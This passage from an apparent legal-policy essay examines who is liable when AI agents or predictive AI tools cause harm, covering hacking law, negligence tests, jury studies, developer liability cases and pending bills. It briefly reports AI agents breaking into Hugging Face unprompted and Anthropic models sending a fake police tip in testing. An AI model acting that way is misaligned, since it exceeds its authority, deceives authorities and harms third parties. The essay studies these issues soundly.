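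A criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank's computers intends the intrusion, so the need to prove intent is no obstacle. But no one at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company noticed only afterwards. A company can be guilty of a federal crime through its employees, but prosecutors generally need an employee who had the guilty knowledge. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Department of Justice's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute for hacks that nobody asked for.

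Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, is more optimistic about existing law. Kajunju thinks only the first company whose agents carried out such a hack could claim ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, companies know what their agents can do, so it is hard to deny that the next hack is at least "knowing".

This has some force, since AI companies have now disclosed several hacks by their agents. But a company that knows its agents sometimes break into computers may not know when one of them is breaking into a particular server. Running the agents anyway looks more like recklessness, which isn't enough under the CFAA because the access itself must be knowing or intentional.

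Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in comments to Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while under existing law "no one could be liable" (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). As a claim about criminal law, this seems right for hacks that nobody intended or knew about.

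Civil law offers more options. Ohm told the Senate that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account. A victim who can prove carelessness does not need to prove intent. But if the developer and the operator both took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails too, and unless some form of strict liability applies, "no one" is legally responsible, as Weil put it. Some civil claims also depend on a state of mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how claims for fraud, defamation and discrimination would work when an AI allegedly causes the harm, and left the question open.

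### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to address hacking by agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that both operators and developers would face criminal and civil liability, but under different legal tests.

The test for operators combines knowledge with recklessness about the damage the agent might do. Roll Call, reporting Hawley's plans shortly before the announcement, described it as liability for reckless deployment. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

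Under these tests, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted a particular break-in or knew about it as it happened. The prosecutor could instead point to human decisions, such as releasing an agent without safeguards or letting it operate freely on the internet. This would close much of the gap that Weil describes, at least for hacking. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is an unusually low bar for a crime that carries a prison sentence.

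American food law has gone even further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in one of the company's warehouses. The prosecution did not have to prove that Park intended or even knew about the violation, but it had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. The Court also accepted that an executive could argue in defence that he had been powerless to do so. Lawmakers can remove intent from a crime, but a court may still consider whether the defendant had control.

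The bill is also narrow, because it would amend only a hacking law, the CFAA. Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Knowingly making a false report to the police is generally a crime for a human, but the bill would not change who is liable when an agent does it. Congress would have to amend other offences too, or write a general rule for acts by agents. Bailey doubts that even changing the CFAA would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral.

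The bill reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) is still a proposal, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senior figures in the Trump administration have argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing AI bills that cover company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), so some version of the proposal may well return. Prosecutors could not apply any version to the Hugging Face attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

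### What a named payer does not supply

Under the strictest of these rules, every operator would have to pay for any harm an AI agent does. The neighbour with the fishpond would then have a simple claim against a homeowner who had used an agent. If the homeowner had used a predictor instead, the neighbour might be worse off, because the homeowner would have acted personally and the neighbour would have to prove negligence. If the aim is to compensate victims, such a rule would remove the advantage of predictors and could even reverse it.

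The homeowner with the agent would still have had no real say in which weedkiller it bought. A rule that makes operators pay for damage gives them a reason to set a spending limit or approve each purchase, but it can't guarantee that these measures will work on a fast and capable agent. An operator who can't supervise such an agent effectively can only decide whether to switch it on, and pay if things go wrong. With a predictor, nothing happens to the lawn unless the homeowner sprays it.

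A statute also cannot make it true that somebody intended a harm. It can let courts punish an operator who neither chose the harm nor knew about it, but many people would think this unfair, and it comes close to the scapegoating that Danaher feared. Courts tend to reserve the heaviest penalties for people who meant to do harm or knowingly ignored a serious risk. Even if a rule names the operator in advance, a judge still has to decide whether the operator did either.

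For that, a court needs evidence of what the operator chose. An agent's logs may record thousands of steps, but the homeowner may have contributed only one sentence asking for a clear lawn by Saturday. If the homeowner instead asked a predictor about the fish and then sprayed the lawn personally, there may be a record of the question and the answer, 0.4. Non-agentic AI therefore keeps its advantage mainly in cases that depend on someone's state of mind, such as criminal trials and claims of recklessness, and only as far as its records show what the operator knew.

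## What must be proved against an operator, and does a predictor make it easier?

A record of an operator's questions and the predictor's answers is useful in court only if it bears on something the operator's opponent has to prove. A prosecutor who accuses the operator of deliberate harm usually has to prove each point beyond reasonable doubt, while an injured person who sues for carelessness usually has to show only that each point is more likely than not.

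| | Deliberate misuse: the prosecutor must prove | Carelessness: the claimant must prove | What a log of queries and answers could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The operator did what the law forbids. | The operator owed the claimant a duty of care and left out a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. | An estimate of the risk, to set against the cost of the precaution. |
| State of mind | The operator intended the harm or knew it would happen. For some offences, ignoring a serious risk is enough. | Nothing about the operator's actual thoughts, but the harm must have been foreseeable. | The question and the answer, dated before the harm. |
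| Causation | The act brought about the harm. | Proper care would have prevented the harm. | Estimates of the risk with and without the precaution. |
| Harm | The harm that the offence specifies, if it specifies one. | A loss that the court can compensate. | Very little. Bills and medical records are better evidence. |

### Deliberate misuse

In the case of the homeowner who wants the neighbour's fish dead, a receipt, a security camera and a test of the pond water could prove that the homeowner sprayed and that the spray killed the fish. The homeowner's state of mind is harder to prove, and a log of the questions put to a predictor could help a great deal. If the homeowner asked about five weedkillers and then bought the one most likely to kill fish, although it was the worst of the five at killing weeds, it would be hard to claim that the purchase was meant only for weeds.

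A single query proves much less. A malicious homeowner and a considerate one might both type, "If I spray this weedkiller tonight, fish in the pond next door will die." The predictor's answer, a probability of 0.4, shows that both knew about the risk, but the prosecutor would need other evidence to show that the malicious one wanted the fish to die.

An order to an AI agent can be more incriminating than a question to a predictor, because an order such as "kill the fish next door" states the aim outright. When someone sets out to do harm, an agent's log may therefore be better evidence of intent than a predictor's. The predictor's log is better evidence when the order to the agent would have been innocuous. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy a vast amount of copyrighted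 material. The request is no evidence that the user knew about the copying or deliberately avoided finding out. If the user had instead asked a predictor whether copying the material would be illegal, read the answer and copied the material anyway, the log would be evidence of knowledge.

Courts already see records of this kind from chatbots. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. These conversations lack the legal privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer (IBTimes UK, *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence*, 2026). Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) describes a Missouri case in which a student, Ryan Schaefer, damaged 17 vehicles and then consulted ChatGPT, which suggested staying quiet and not leaving evidence. The transcript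 ended up in police records, and Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage. Because the conversation came after the damage, it is better evidence of who did it than of what Schaefer had intended.

Chatbot histories are revealing partly because people confide in chatbots. Someone who types a bare statement into a predictor and gets back a number has less reason to explain why they want to know. The prosecutor must also prove who typed the statement.

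### Carelessness and the Hand formula

In a negligence claim, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the operator did not take. The best-known test for this is the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a case about a sunken barge.

The barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner would be liable if the burden of taking precautions (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). He decided that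 the owner should have had somebody on board during working hours and so had to bear part of the loss.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. A more exact version of the formula therefore says that an operator should take a precaution if it costs less than the reduction in expected loss:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of the loss without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it.

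Suppose a company keeps a chemical tank beside a river. It asks a predictor whether the tank will leak during its lifetime and do $50 million of damage to a fishery downstream. The predictor gives a probability of 2%. The company then asks again, assuming it builds a second wall around the tank, and the probability falls to 0.5%. The wall would cost $400,000.

- Without the wall, the expected loss is 0.02 × $50 million = $1,000,000.
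- With the wall, the expected loss is 0.005 × $50 million = $250,000.
- The wall therefore saves $750,000 in expectation.

This is more than the wall costs, so the company would be negligent not to build it.

Suppose the company doesn't build the wall and the tank leaks. Without a predictor, each side might hire an expert to argue about how likely a leak should have seemed beforehand. With a predictor, the fishery can present a 2% risk estimate documented before the leak. If the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 2% happen about 2% of the time, the company can hardly claim that the leak was unforeseeable.

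The company also cannot easily defend itself by saying that 2% is a small risk. In 1966 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, ruled on a fire that started after a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The chance of a fire had seemed very small, but the court held the ship's operators liable because a reasonable engineer would have known of the risk and could have stopped the spill at no cost.

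The log can also help prove causation. If the wall would have cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, it would have prevented about three leaks in four, so it is more likely than not that it would have prevented this one. If it would have cut the risk only to 1.5%, it would have prevented one leak in four. The fishery might then lose on causation, even if the wall was so cheap that the company should have built it. Courts are wary of relying on statistics alone, so the fishery would still want evidence about how the tank failed.

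If the wall cost $900,000, the same log would protect the company, which could use it to show that it had considered the wall and had a good reason not to build it. *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a note on AB 316 by the law firm Baker Botts, similarly advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight as evidence of reasonable care.

All of this depends on fairly small differences in probability. In the original example, the wall is worth building only if the risk without it is above 1.3%. An investigator would need roughly a thousand comparable predictions to tell whether events rated at 2% happen 2% of the time or only 1.2%, and there may not be a thousand comparable tanks. The fishery could reply that the company should have acted on the best estimate it had. But if the predictor had wrongly given 1%, the company could defend itself with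 the same argument.

### How jurors treat an ignored warning

Juries don't usually calculate expected losses. Ignoring an AI's warning isn't in principle negligent, though jurors may be less forgiving. Diagnostic Imaging reports a study in *Radiology* which concluded that radiologists do not breach the standard of care by disregarding a computer's mark on an area that experienced radiologists judge to be normal.

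Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. Participants read about a patient who had sued a radiologist, either for missing a brain bleed (652 participants) or for missing a cancer (682). Each read one of five versions of the case and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided with the patient:

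| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI. | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality. | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong. | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality. | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false. | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed an abnormality looked worse if the AI had caught it, but did not look significantly better if the AI had missed it too. Bernstein suggests, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling participants that half of the AI's alerts were false helped correct this impression, removing the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI in the brain-bleed case but less than half of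 it in the cancer case.

The AI in the experiment raised an alert, whereas a predictor would have given a probability, perhaps 0.5. Jurors would see how uncertain the warning was, which should make them fairer to an operator who had a good reason to disregard it. But the cancer results suggest that many jurors would still hold the warning against the operator.

The same team followed up on the brain-bleed case with 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, close to the 72.9% in the original study. The figure fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result. An operator might therefore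 benefit from recording a judgement before consulting a predictor, although AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict the outcome of real cases.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question with more people, repeating a 2021 American experiment and extending it to Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. Among 1,202 American adults, doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45 on average, and those who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI advised an unusual dose, doctors scored about the same whether they accepted or rejected it.

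Whether the doctor gave the standard or the unusual dose, the decision scored 0.42 points lower if the AI had advised the other. This supports Bernstein and colleagues' finding that contrary advice from an AI counts against a professional. But the effect is modest, and even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale. The 248 German physicians in the study also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

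People can also blame operators for reasons unrelated to anything in a log. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with 199 American mock jurors, a third of the jurors assigned some of the fault for an accident to the AI. When they learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim or the user.

### Reasons not to ask

If a warning can count against operators, some will do whatever it advises. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, 21 of whom were concerned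 about their legal position when they overrode the AI. The argument for predictors assumes that operators choose freely, and fear of liability makes their choice less free.

Other operators may try to avoid having a warning on record. The chemical company could simply not ask about leaks. It could ask something vague, such as whether the site meets industry standards, and file the reassuring answer. It could also ask about leaks and then delete the log.

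Radiologists faced a similar choice with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013) reports a survey of users that received 45 replies. Of the respondents, 71.1% rarely or never saved the marks, and 82.2% worried that saved marks might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The sample was small and self-selected, and some marks may have gone unsaved for reasons other than fear of liability. Watts, who worked with the early systems, recalls that they did not store the marks. When later systems did, hospital staff met with lawyers to discuss the risk.

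Watts describes the danger as "the discoverability of a non-error that looks like malpractice". The software marked many harmless spots, so if hospitals kept every mark, a cancer would eventually appear in a spot a radiologist had reasonably dismissed. The same could happen to a careful company. If it asks a predictor about 500 separate hazards and the predictor correctly gives each a 2% chance, about ten will happen. After each accident, the injured person will have a document containing a warning, and a jury may never hear about the 490 or so hazards that never happened.

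Some professionals see records as protection. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, report that some radiologists now write down why they disagree with an AI, although this slows their work. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) found that doctors hoped documentation would protect them. But in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one doctor worried that recording whether they had accepted the AI's advice could affect their liability.

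### Wilful blindness and duties to keep records

Refusing to query a predictor is a poor defence in a negligence case. A query is almost no burden, so under the Hand formula a company with a predictor should ask about any serious hazard it has reason to suspect. The fishery could also query a saved copy of the predictor after the leak, to show what the company would have learned had it asked.

*CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door*, by Ridley, describes a precedent of sorts. A patient sued over a mammogram from 1998, and a defence expert later ran detection software on the old films. The software marked nothing, the jury sided with the radiologist, and an appeal court accepted the results as evidence. A predictor used in this way would have to predate the accident, since a later version might have been trained on data about the leak.

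Crimes that require knowledge are harder to prove against someone who never asked about the relevant facts. The usual reply is wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the doctrine applies only if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

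The defendant in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents, without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found no problem, but the Court applied a doctrine from criminal law to this civil case and held that the company had been wilfully blind. An operator who leaves the crucial fact out of a query to get a reassuring answer is doing much the same thing.

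The first condition severely limits the doctrine. A company that suspects a 2% risk of a leak does not believe that a leak is highly probable, so it is not wilfully blind if it avoids asking. It may also be hard to prove why somebody did not ask. And wilful blindness can replace proof of knowledge, but not proof that anyone wanted the harm.

Deleting records carries its own risks. Once a company expects a lawsuit, American courts require it to preserve relevant evidence, and destroying that evidence is called spoliation. If the company deleted electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company. Even without that instruction, a missing record may look bad. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist quoted by AuntMinnie (2005), argued that doctors are better off defending a mistake than defending themselves without data.

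The duty to preserve evidence, however, generally begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably likely, so a company that deletes every query after a week may have nothing left to preserve when the tank leaks. Legislatures can instead require operators to keep logs from the start. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, whose operators must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. But many people have years to sue, the duty would not cover a homeowner asking about weedkiller, and logs can only preserve answers to questions that someone asked.

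### Texas's intent-based law

Texas focuses on what operators intended. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as California's AB 316, and Baker Botts describes it as emphasising intentional misconduct over liability based on impact. Among other things, the Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves or others. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. People injured by carelessness can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

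Suppose a predictor gives a 90% probability that an employer's planned software for screening job applicants will reject older applicants more often than younger ones, and the employer uses the software anyway. The log of this prediction is good evidence that the employer knew about the likely effect, but under the Texas Act a disparate impact is not enough by itself to demonstrate intent to discriminate. The attorney general would need further evidence, such as an email in which a manager asked for a younger workforce.

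An intent-based law gives operators less reason to avoid asking about risks, because a record of what they knew will seldom be enough to prove they intended the harm. The Texas Act goes further by offering a defence to those who discover a violation through their own testing. But an intent-based law also gives the employer who reads the 90% estimate less reason to act on it.

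## Is the developer of a predictor responsible for what operators do with it?

A developer sued over a predictor can use the argument for predictors as a ready defence, by pointing to the human who chose the harmful act. California's AB 316 would not prevent this, because it stops defendants from blaming an AI but not from blaming another person.

American law is unsettled on whether the defence should work. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says it is an open question whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Courts have treated a predictor's wrong answer to a careful operator differently from a right answer to a malicious one.

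### Who could have prevented the harm?

The spiteful homeowner in the earlier example asks a predictor which weedkiller is most likely to kill the fish next door. The same answer would help an angler or a water company avoid that weedkiller, and the developer cannot see which of them is asking. Chemistry teachers and librarians are not liable for poisonings by people they have taught or lent books to. If developers were liable for every misuse, they would withhold much true information, mostly from people who meant no harm.

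The opposing argument, from the economics of law, is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The spiteful homeowner intends the harm, so he or she won't take precautions. The developer might, and one filter would work against every operator who asks the same question. The developer can also usually pay damages, while a poisoner may have no money. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress place the costs on those responsible and most able to prevent harm, and make the parties jointly and severally liable. The neighbour could then collect the full amount from either the homeowner or the developer, and whoever paid could seek a contribution from the other.

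Joint liability removes much of the conflict between these positions, because the homeowner remains guilty even if the developer also has to pay. But anyone who accepts joint liability can no longer claim that the operator alone is responsible for a predictor's harms.

### When the answer is wrong

American courts have rarely held publishers liable for factual errors. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their claims against the American publisher. Strict product liability did not apply because it covers only the physical book, and the ideas in the book had caused the harm. The negligence claim failed because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book and had no duty to check it.

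The same court had been much stricter about aeronautical charts. Jeppesen, a company that turns government data into charts for pilots, lost *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) after a plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales, but the two drawings looked as if they used the same one. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court held Jeppesen liable even though the error was in the government's own landing procedure, which the company had reproduced faithfully.

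The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart, which pilots use as a technical instrument, to a compass. They compared the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

A predictor looks more like the compass, because it gives the operator a number to act on. The comparison fits better as the predictor becomes more reliable. A written explanation from LawZero's Explainer would be closer to the mushroom book. *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, suggests that courts may try to separate the two. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites it as a case where a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. The judge allowed the claim in 2025 to the extent that it concerned defects in the app rather than ideas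 the chatbot expressed.

A German court has gone further by treating an AI's answer as Google's own statement. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, described a publisher as known for dubious business practices when its name was searched together with the German word for a scam. Two related publishing companies sued. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction they wanted, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

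For about two decades, German courts had held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why a Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews. The overviews summarised the results in their own words and structure, opening with "Yes". They also linked the publishers who sued to disreputable firms, although none of the cited pages made that connection. Because the false claims didn't appear on any website, the publishers would have had nobody to sue if Google were protected.

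Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) supports the ruling, arguing that companies are liable for their human writers' errors, so excusing AI errors would give them a reason to replace those writers with AI.

Suppose an operator enters the statement "This publisher runs subscription scams" and a predictor returns 0.9. That number appears in no source, and the publisher has nobody else to sue, so much of the Munich reasoning applies. But the predictor generated no text of its own, and a probability shows some uncertainty, which Google's overview did not. A court could reasonably decide either way.

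The ruling is preliminary, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). The court did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained on 2 February when a similar text appeared again on 10 February. Other German courts have reasoned similarly, and Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal from Hamm. None of this is much guidance on deliberate misuse, because Google's own text did the damage and the people who searched had done nothing wrong.

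### When the answer is right

In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. He followed instructions from *Hit Man*, a manual sold by a small publisher called Paladin. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, allowed the case to go to trial. Paladin settled in 1999.

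The ruling in *Rice* depended on an unusual concession. Paladin had accepted, only for the purposes of its motion to end the case early, that it intended the manual to help criminals and knew that killers would use it. The court thought the constitutional protection of free speech might well cover a publisher who could foresee that some readers would misuse a book but did not intend to help them. The developer of a general-purpose predictor does not intend to help poisoners, so *Rice* would be a weak precedent against it.

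Gun makers have an even stronger defence in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm from a criminal's misuse of them. Congress reasoned that a company should not be liable for crimes committed with a product that worked as designed, which is nearly the same argument as the one for operator responsibility.

The Act has exceptions. A seller can be liable for supplying a gun to someone who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. A company can also be liable if it knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation helped cause the harm. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt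 to use an exception against Smith & Wesson and other gun companies. Mexico had alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and the Court held that this did not amount to aiding the illegal sales.

No comparable statute protects AI developers. The closest is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields internet companies from liability for information that other people provide, but a predictor produces its estimates itself.

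The comparison with guns is also weak because the developer of a predictor can have more control than a gun maker. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it leaves the factory, but a developer that runs a predictor on its own servers receives every query and can refuse to answer any of them. The comparison fits better for an open-weight predictor, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. In that case, the developer can decide whether to release the parameters but cannot stop any later use.

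### What the guardrail's estimate proves

LawZero's design would put the developer's foresight on record, if the developer keeps the guardrail's logs. As LawZero explains, before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks for two further estimates. One is the probability that releasing the answer will cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. The other is the probability of the same outcome if the scaffold releases nothing. The difference is the risk that the answer adds:

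added risk = P(harm if released) − P(harm if withheld)

If the risk is above a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "no prediction".

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer will cause a listed harm, and the scaffold withholds it. LawZero does not give the chance of harm if the answer is withheld. If it were 5%, answering would add 25 percentage points of risk.

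When the guardrail withholds an answer, the record is good evidence that the developer took care. Cases in which it releases an answer are more difficult. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at one percentage point, the guardrail estimates that an answer about a toxin adds 0.8 points, and the scaffold releases it. A user makes the toxin and kills somebody with it, and the victim's family sues the developer for negligence.

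The developer would struggle to call the misuse unforeseeable, since its own system had estimated the risk before the user saw the answer. It would also have difficulty arguing that the poisoner's free choice broke the chain of causation. American courts generally reject that argument when the risk of such a crime is the reason for taking a precaution, and preventing such crimes is one of the guardrail's purposes.

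Under the Hand formula, however, a developer who foresees a harm is negligent only if the burden of preventing it is less than the expected loss. The burden of withholding an answer is the value that honest users lose. If the loss from a death is $10 million, an added risk of 0.8 percentage points has an expected cost of $80,000 (0.008 × $10 million). The developer should have withheld the answer unless it was worth at least that much to the average person who would ask for it. If the harm were $1,000 worth of dead fish, the expected cost would be $8, and releasing the answer would probably be reasonable. A single risk threshold would treat these two answers alike, so a careful developer would set lower thresholds for graver harms.

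The family must also prove that the answer made the difference. Two records with the same added risk could lead to opposite results:

| | Risk if released | Risk if withheld | Added risk | Share of harms after release that the answer caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure procedure | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 80% |
| Widely known procedure | 10.0% | 9.2% | 0.8 points | 8% |

The answer about the obscure procedure more likely than not caused the death. The killer would probably have managed without the answer about the widely known one, so the family would probably lose in that case. This calculation assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the answer prevents no harms.

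Some answers prevent harm. If the predictor gives a 0.4 chance that a weedkiller will kill the fish next door, most homeowners will not spray, though a spiteful one may be encouraged. The added risk is an average over everyone who might ask, so it could well be negative. The developer would then have foreseen that someone might misuse the answer, but would also have good evidence that providing it saves fish overall. A court should find that reasonable, even though the spiteful homeowner's neighbour may still lose fish.

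Jurors may be harsher than the formula implies. In experiments published in 2000, the legal scholar W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if they had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A threshold is a written decision about how much risk to accept, and a lawyer could present it to a jury as one.

A developer might therefore be tempted, as operators are, to avoid asking the predictor or to delete its answers. A court can still ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated, and now that LawZero has published a method, it's harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have tried to make an estimate. But if a court treats the predictor's answers as protected speech, even a recorded estimate of 30% may not be enough to hold the developer liable, because it shows foresight, whereas Paladin had conceded intent.

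### Laws and bills that choose a side

Legislators are pulling in both directions. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US) | The professional who uses the AI. The developer is immune if it meets certain conditions. | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | The developer, and operators who substantially modify or intentionally misuse the AI | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
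| CLAIM Act (US) | The developer, even if it took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | The developer, distributor and operator of a defective model, jointly, if they helped cause the harm | Model text for US states, with no legal force unless a state adopts it |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | The developer, without proof of fault | Model text, published in July 2026 |
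| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer, as the manufacturer of a product | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

AIP's bill-tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual sexual images. Both Senate bills have the same January deadline as the Hawley-Murphy bill.

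The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, comes closest to the idea that the operator should be responsible. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI should verify its output and stand behind their advice (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI's errors when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish how it tested the AI, what instructions govern the AI's behaviour and how the AI is known to fail, and update this information within 30 days of finding a serious new failure.

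This immunity would not cover a homeowner's query, because a homeowner is not a professional serving a client. It covers only errors, so a correct answer about a toxin would fall outside it. It also does not protect recklessness, and a guardrail log showing that the developer knowingly released a very dangerous answer could be evidence of recklessness.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes the opposite approach by treating AI systems as products. Its definition includes software that makes "predictions", so it would plainly cover a predictor. An operator who has neither modified nor misused the system can leave the case if the developer is solvent and before the court. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the operator can be liable in its place. A hospital that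 carefully used a predictor from a failed start-up might therefore have to pay for the start-up's mistakes.

According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), someone who claims a design defect would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. A guardrail could make this easier, because the claimant could propose the same predictor with a lower threshold. The developer would reply that a lower threshold would also have withheld useful answers from honest people.

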